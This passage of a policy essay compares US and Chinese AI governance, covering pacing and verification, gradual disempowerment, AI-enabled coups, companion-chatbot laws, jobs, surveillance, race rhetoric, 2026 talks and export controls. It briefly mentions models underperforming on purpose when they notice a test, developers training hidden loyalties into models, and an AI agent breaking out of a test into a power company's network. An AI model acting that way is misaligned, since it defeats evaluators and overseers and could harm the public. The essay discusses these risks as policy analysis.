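Some Chinese researchers have publicly argued for limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists in signing a statement on "red lines" at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule addresses the same process as Amodei's waiting period, but an engineer at the company developing the system could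 presumably give the approval, so the rule alone might not slow anyone down.

Many Chinese developers have a practical reason not to slow down. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), they too are working on self-improving AI, but because they have less computing power and slower progress, they think the point at which it might run out of control is still far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. This complicates Amodei's strategy, because chip controls may preserve the American lead while making the danger look more distant to the people he wants to persuade.

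Official Chinese opinion may be shifting. In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

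China has at least shown, with its 2023 chatbot rules, that it can make companies wait months before a public release. But a pacing agreement would also have to cover training and research inside the companies.

### What inspectors would have to measure

Verification is the weakest part of the case for a two-country agreement, because a limit that nobody can check slows only those who keep their word. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that the industry would first have to agree on what "paced" development means. The standard could cover what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they split resources between running current models and developing new ones. Amodei's waiting period adds a limit on which models may help with research.

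| What the limit covers | What inspectors would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model's abilities | Results of tests for hacking, biological weapons and AI research | A model may do worse on purpose if it notices the test |
| Computing power | Number of chips and records of what they run | The same chips can train models and serve customers |
| Resources for new models | Budgets and the work that staff and chips actually do | A company can relabel its projects |
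| Use of new models in research | Logs showing which model wrote code or ran experiments | Inspectors need access to a company's most secret work |

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to count, and the count doesn't have to be perfect. The hypothetical San Francisco company's 50,000 chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. If it hid a tenth of them from inspectors, those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months. But if better methods let the company train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing, the hidden chips would need less than five months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved.

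A cap on training would also miss some self-improvement. A company could stay under the cap while thousands of copies of an existing model searched for better training methods. To catch this, inspectors would need to see what the copies were doing.

Amodei's evaluators could see it, because they would have access to internal models, logs and staff communications. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. This could work well between American companies if the law required it and the evaluators were independent of the companies they inspected.

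Checking compliance with binding limits would be much harder between the two countries. American inspectors might have to work inside DeepSeek and Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic, though both governments have already acted to protect these companies' technology from foreigners. Each country could instead inspect its own companies and share the results, but each would have to trust the other's inspectors. Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after the developer has released them.

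Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington start preparing verification measures through its AI dialogue with Beijing, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity. The two governments could do this before deciding whether to slow anything down. That is close to what the employees asked for in July.

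Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If one side led by only three months, an inspection that took four months to confirm a violation could come too late to protect the side that had complied.

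## The case that dependence and concentrated power are the larger danger

Even a perfect inspection system for frontier models would not determine who controls the models that pass or how much society depends on them. Some researchers think these two things will mainly shape the long-run relationship between societies and AI. A country could avoid every AI disaster, and its people could still end up with no influence over their government or economy.

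### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people push them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps even more because these institutions need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers who will follow orders.

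AI could remove that need through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Suppose an insurer lets AI settle its claims and cuts its prices. Competitors that keep human reviewers lose customers, so they switch too. As wages shrink across the economy, the government gets more of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits, and it loses less revenue if it neglects workers. The companies spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that let them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

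A whole society could passively lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone, and a test for deception or escape wouldn't detect it. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the extreme version, people eventually can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of AI's benefits may fall behind one that doesn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

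Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the people in this scenario hardly fight back. Every feedback loop speeds up the decline, though people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. The anger over robotaxis in Wuhan supports this objection, because it made Chinese officials take job losses more seriously. But Kulveit and colleagues could answer that protest works while employers and the state still need the protesters, and that AI surveillance could later make protest much harder. If both sides are right, a lot depends on whether people object early enough.

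### Coups with fewer accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research organisation, describes a faster danger, that AI could help someone seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would weaken this check.

A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and the loyalty would remain after the army adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. To prevent this, the Forethought researchers want rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies with access to the strongest systems.

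The argument that AI could enable a coup is still hypothetical, since it requires AI that can replace most of the people a plotter depends on. But it shows why keeping AI under human control isn't enough. A model that always obeys its owner poses little risk of loss of control, but the same obedience would make it ideal for carrying out a coup.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will replace people so thoroughly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved enormously since then, but American unemployment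 was still below 5% when Narayanan and Kapoor revisited the subject in May 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, inequality and mass surveillance. But they expect people to cause these harms by using AI as a tool, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human work. This contradicts Kulveit and colleagues, who think companies that insist on strict human oversight lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Evidence from insurers and hospitals could eventually settle the dispute. If those that drop human review gain customers without many more accidents or lawsuits, Kulveit and colleagues will look right.

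Narayanan and Kapoor also think that rivals can match frontier models within months, so a small group couldn't keep a dangerous capability to itself for long. This is a weak answer to the coup scenario, because a coup may take only days.

The proposed remedies conflict as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means helping hospitals, power companies and others withstand attacks whatever tools attackers use. They oppose "nonproliferation", which would keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models, because it concentrates power and fails badly once a model leaks. They would rather spread capable models widely and regulate, sector by sector, how people use them. Kulveit and colleagues want to limit what AI may decide or own.

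Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government measure more extraordinary, and think it needs a stronger justification, if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order that made Anthropic cut off its newest models overnight fits this description well, while voluntary testing before release is much milder.

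They admit that resilience requires patient work across many agencies, which the federal government does badly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, also objects to their reasoning from history. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, are a good test case because researchers can already measure some of the dependence. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI or let it make personal decisions for them. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them.

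Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But even at one in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such cases. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with these signs more favourably than average. If customers like the behaviour that harms them, competition is unlikely to correct it. However, the main figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next.

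China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties. Providers must not encourage dependence or damage users' real relationships. When someone shows signs of addiction, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

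California and New York focus their chatbot rules on children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes default time limits that only a parent can change. New York's legislators banned 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. An earlier New York law already requires chatbots to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

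| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | April 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those offering ongoing emotional interaction | Those able to meet a user's social needs | Those giving ongoing, adaptive responses |
| People protected | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Mainly children | Minors, and anyone the company hasn't confirmed is an adult |
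| Main limits for minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default; no push notifications | No posing as a human or friend; no flattery; no encouraging secrecy |
| Check before launch | Safety assessment sent to the provincial regulator | Documented risk assessment | Age checks required from 1 January 2027 |

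Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the Chinese draft went well beyond content control, and expected its effect to depend on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes work assistants, educational services and customer service that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. It still controls content, though, because the article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids "historical nihilism", a term officials use for accounts of history that undermine the Party.

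New York's definition is broad enough to cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. A homework chatbot that told a 16-year-old "I'm your tutor" might break the ban on claiming a professional relationship. The law doesn't define flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of "vague language" and said the law could cut children off from useful tools, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) have similar complaints about their own country's rules. They find the definitions loose and the categories of vulnerable users too simple, and want providers to consider a person's mental condition as well.

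In China, the CAC and several other agencies enforce the rules. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, but officials can order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check that a chatbot has completed its assessment and filing. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a thousand violations could cost $25 million. Courts can also order a company to delete models trained on unlawfully collected data, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

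American states can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, as Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of ordinary regulation. The legal review site Jotwell points out that their case against extraordinary measures doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, so it doesn't apply to the new chatbot laws either.

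### Who protects workers

Job losses are a more direct test of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because people who are no longer needed at work lose bargaining power as well as income. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that he twice asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. The sample is tiny and not random, but policy documents have changed in the same direction.

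Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan. In June 2024, a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the subject spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the robotaxis by repeatedly booking and cancelling them, but he found no record of it.

The Chinese government now also worries about public anxiety over AI. An article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* said that "technological anxiety must also be controllable" and told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. Fear of unrest gives officials a reason both to protect workers and to suppress discussion of the problem.

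The protections are still modest. AI Plus calls for employment risk assessments, and a national standard explains how to do them, but they aren't compulsory. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company could not fire someone on the grounds that AI could now do the job. The arbitrator reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it had to bear the risk. Sheehan suspects that officials see such rulings as a way to slow the transition. Xi has shown little interest in more generous welfare, and warned in 2022 against an "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

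The push for rapid adoption makes this harder. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that the plan could cause harm by succeeding. A student who chooses a subject at 18 may find the whole field transformed by 22, and unemployed graduates could threaten the stability the Party wants.

American employers can generally dismiss people whose work AI can do, although federal law requires larger companies to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The administration's AI Action Plan tells the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs and support retraining. American workers therefore have less protection against such dismissals than Chinese workers do, but unlike Chinese workers, they can form independent unions and campaign for better laws. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the freedom to organise may matter more in the long run than a rule that officials can withdraw.

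Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger safety nets. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on them, because the government gains economic power over people when they live on state payments instead of paying taxes. This is a reason to make the payments a legal right, so that officials can't easily withhold them from critics, but it isn't a good reason to leave people without an income.

### Surveillance and the right to object

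In the United States, the main limits on state surveillance come from the Constitution and older laws. The government generally needs a warrant to tap a phone or put a camera in a home. But Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Mounk that the government can often acquire data in other ways. Agencies have bought location records from data brokers, for instance. AI makes such records more revealing because it can search far more of them than human analysts could.

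An AI company can also refuse to help. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of government control. The case also shows that a company's refusal does little to protect the public, since the government can look for another supplier.

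China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to government bodies as well as companies. But it lets officials collect data without consent when their legal duties require it, and without telling people when notice would interfere with those duties. Courts answer to the Party, so a citizen has little chance of stopping political surveillance through a lawsuit.

The two countries differ more on censorship. American courts would probably strike down a rule that required every chatbot to pass a political content test, because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. Trump has instead used the government's buying power, ordering federal agencies in July 2025 to avoid models with what he considers ideological bias. A company that refuses can lose federal contracts but can still sell its model to everyone else.

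China's written rights look stronger than America's when a company makes the decision. Under the same privacy law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse one made by a machine alone. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Colorado's repealed AI law would have let people appeal some decisions to a human.

Chinese chatbot providers must accept complaints and appeals and say how long they will take to respond. New York's attorney general must run a public complaints website. California's first companion-chatbot law went further by giving injured people the right to sue, according to Jones Walker's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025). Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act.

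### When one protection creates another danger

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who use one institution to restrain another may become more dependent on the first, a problem they call "shifted burdens." China's filing system carries this risk because a regulator that can delay a chatbot for months can also press its developer for things no published rule requires, such as help identifying critics.

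The Chinese rules on companion chatbots create a similar problem. To notice that a user is suicidal and contact the family, a provider has to monitor intimate conversations and know whom to call. The rules require security measures such as encryption, and they restrict sharing the data except where other laws allow it. New York's age checks also require personal information, but companies must delete it after use and offer a method that doesn't rely only on government ID.

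Self-policing avoids giving the state this leverage but leaves the power with a few companies. The White House Accord's controls focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. A model with a hidden loyalty to its developer's chief executive could pass those checks. An outside auditor might find the loyalty, but the company chooses the auditor.

Giving the government power to block unsafe models, as Amodei proposes, would restrain the companies, but a president could also use that power against unfriendly ones. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader suggests that leaders could use the fear of a coup to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Appeals to a court and reports to more than one public body would make such abuse harder.

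Incident reporting and whistleblower protection have a smaller downside, because they give outsiders information without letting any official decide who may release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor support both, and California's SB 53 includes both. These measures would make a plot harder to hide, though they wouldn't stop someone determined to carry it out.

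## Whether competition between the two countries rules out strict regulation

Almost every proposal for binding AI rules in the United States meets the objection that China would pull ahead. The objection combines three claims: that strict rules slow a country down, that the two countries are in a race the United States must not lose, and that rivals can't agree to mutual limits. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

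### Whether rules slow a country down

China's record is relevant because it has regulated AI more heavily than any other country. Sheehan points out that when its chatbot rules took effect in August 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and the gap seemed likely to grow. The approval process delayed launches by months and drove some companies out of generative AI. Yet about a year and a half after the rules took effect, DeepSeek had models that competed with the best American ones and used computing power more efficiently. Alarmed investors sold American technology shares, which lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

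Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused this success. He concludes only that heavy regulation and rapid progress are compatible. Nobody can know whether China would have caught up sooner without the rules.

Other causes probably mattered more. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build large systems. The United States has the advantage in money and chips, which Sheehan says helped American companies regain some of their lead over the past year. The gap narrowed and then partly reopened while China's testing rules stayed in place, which suggests the rules had a fairly small effect.

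Talent is a more complicated explanation than it looks, because many Chinese AI researchers go abroad. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

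Chinese companies also had a shortcut in distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of aggressively distilling American models. A leading country has no stronger models to copy, so China's experience shows that a country can catch up under heavy rules, which is easier than leading under them.

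The Chinese rules delay the launch of a public service, but not the training of the next model. China's record is therefore reassuring about proposals to test models before release. It is much less relevant to pacing proposals, such as a mandatory wait before a new model helps to build its successor, because these are meant to slow companies down.

### How large the American lead is

If rules do slow companies down, the size of the American lead over China determines how much delay the United States can accept. Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Most published estimates are lower, and they vary.

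The British AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla put the gap at four months in a September report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In April, the American standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reports.

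Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, measured DeepSeek's gap with US rivals at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Comparing that 2.3-point difference with a gap in months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. DeepSeek is nearly five months behind if the top score rises by half a point a month, but about five weeks behind if it rises by two points a month.

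The choice of task makes an even bigger difference. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. But on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the American and British institutes published the same month. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models 28.5.

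Developers can also prepare for well-known benchmarks. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares these benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its highest-effort setting, which uses far more computing than most customers would pay for. He estimates that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

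Rankings change with each release. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models. An estimate made just after a big Chinese launch will therefore overstate China's position. All these estimates also leave out models that companies keep for their own use.

A 30-day test before release would use up only part of the American lead under every estimate given in months. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it under most of those estimates. Trump cited the large American lead as a reason not to slow down, but if the lead is as large as he says, slowing down is safer than the published estimates imply.

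### Who gains from calling it a race

American technology companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument over the next eight years, drawing on its author's research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

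In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that would have required safety tests before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

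The argument has also helped companies get public money. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most things people can), and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that it was just a sales pitch. According to Transformer, Samm Sacks (a researcher on Chinese technology policy, not David Sacks) calls it an open secret in Washington that mentioning China helps almost any proposal succeed.

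Companies disagree about how America can win, and their positions usually match their interests. Anthropic wants tight limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits "misguided" and says America will win by selling its technology to the world.

This history is a good reason to distrust a company that brings up China when a bill would cost it money, though a claim that benefits the company can still be true. Transformer discloses its own connections to the dispute. Its main funder also paid for two research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

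There is fairly good evidence that China's government is not racing towards AGI in particular. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one large project. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors.

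The reply is that the rivalry is real whatever Chinese leaders call their goal. Chinese companies are months behind, compete with American ones for customers, and would presumably keep going if the Americans stopped. This is why Amodei thinks democracies can slow down for only as long as their lead. It is a strong argument against one country slowing down for long on its own, even if Chinese leaders don't believe in AGI.

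But people who use the argument rarely say how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked this in Washington and got no clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that a bigger lead is always better, which would mean there is never a right time to slow down.

Qian also doubts that China's other strengths would let it leap ahead during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does little for an AI company that can't get enough advanced chips. China is also said to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

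Talk of a race can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for those arguing for guardrails in China.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they set up two boards to manage trade and investment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI, led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

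The two countries also agreed in Washington in late September to create a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke out of a test and got into an American power company's network, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before American officials treated it as an attack.

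The channel is still mostly a plan. The White House gave no starting date, and it didn't say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom notes. A company might also hide an incident from its own government, which would then have nothing to report.

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious as the summit ended, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A verified slowdown would need inspections, which this attitude makes unlikely.

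The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called more generally for the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version does not define "major" or specify whether a human is "involved" if an officer approves a hundred AI-chosen targets in ten minutes.

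At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

The United States and China can agree on AI, at least where an accident could hurt both and neither has to give up progress. They haven't yet agreed to test models, let alone delay them.

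### Concerns that both countries have put in writing

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which further talks might succeed. They collected 44 documents from governments and AI companies, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or method of regulation each discussed, then graded how closely the two countries' views matched.

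| Overlap | Risks | Ways of dealing with them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI itself to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unfamiliar conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluating models; testing them with deliberate attacks |
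| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong matches between the two countries' documents are on fairly uncontroversial subjects. Most severe risks fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the match is only moderate and partly superficial. Documents from both countries mention chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese state think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order, Biden asked how much AI would add to what a person could already find on the internet. If the two governments agreed to "test for chemical risks", one might check whether a chatbot refuses certain questions while the other measured how much it helps an amateur in a laboratory.

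The findings are also dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of their 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. They left out state laws. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the change of president but expect some continuity, such as in American chip controls and work on international standards. The American documents showed much more concern about loss of control over AI than the Chinese ones did. Since then, China's standards committee has written about that risk at length, while the White House has focused mostly on hacking.

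Rival countries have agreed on narrow points before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while they were still building weapons to use against each other. Biden and Xi also agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, goes further because it covers all major military actions.

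### American limits on chips and remote access

While they talk, both governments are tightening their export controls. The Biden administration imposed broad limits on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022. Trump partly relaxed them, and in December 2025 allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% charge. The more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits. The Chinese government then asked its companies to pause their orders while it decided how many Chinese chips they would also have to buy, according to the Russian site ServerNews.

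Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

On 15 November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule on such remote access (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need a licence to sell the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, unless the buyer is American-owned and its supplier reports every month. WilmerHale's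 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centres already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier for the company in San Francisco, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer therefore can't do that much training at one data centre in any useful time and stay under the limit. The bureau adds together centres that share their workloads, so spreading the work over dozens of centres wouldn't avoid the limit.

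The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The bureau used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. The administration went ahead with the rule even though the bill hasn't become law.

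The remote-access rule makes it hard to defend the general claim that competition rules out strict regulation. It requires licences, makes suppliers investigate their customers and costs American companies sales, and the Trump administration adopted it because of the competition with China. The administration accepts strict rules when they hold back a rival but resists binding rules on how American developers build and release their models.

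The timing also suggests that export controls don't prevent talks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. Bessent, whose Treasury Department helped write the rule, had also negotiated the incident channel.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has also begun to restrict exports of AI technology. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a national list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies could not export six of the AI technologies at all and would need a licence for the other 17. Chinese analysts and industry experts argue in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that China once relied on imported technology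 but now exports it too, so it has to update the list to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

The proposed bans cover some tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on data that the state considers vital to national security. The licences matter more for ordinary frontier models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need one to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of these tests:

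- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities when the company exports it.

The last test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the ministries do not name a ranking body, and that a high ranking in a single category, such as how often people use the model, might be enough.

Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with 3 trillion parameters. It can let foreign customers use the model over the internet without a licence, because the weights stay on its own servers. It needs a licence to install the model on a customer's machines in Singapore. If it wants to publish the weights, it can get an "automatic" licence under the draft. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them.

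Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, thinks the effect on open-weight models will depend on how automatic these licences are. The commerce ministry has suggested that a company could report a release and go ahead immediately, but automatic licences for importing goods usually take ten working days. Colville expects the ministries mainly to monitor releases. The licences would still let the government delay or block a release to protect a Chinese lead or to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

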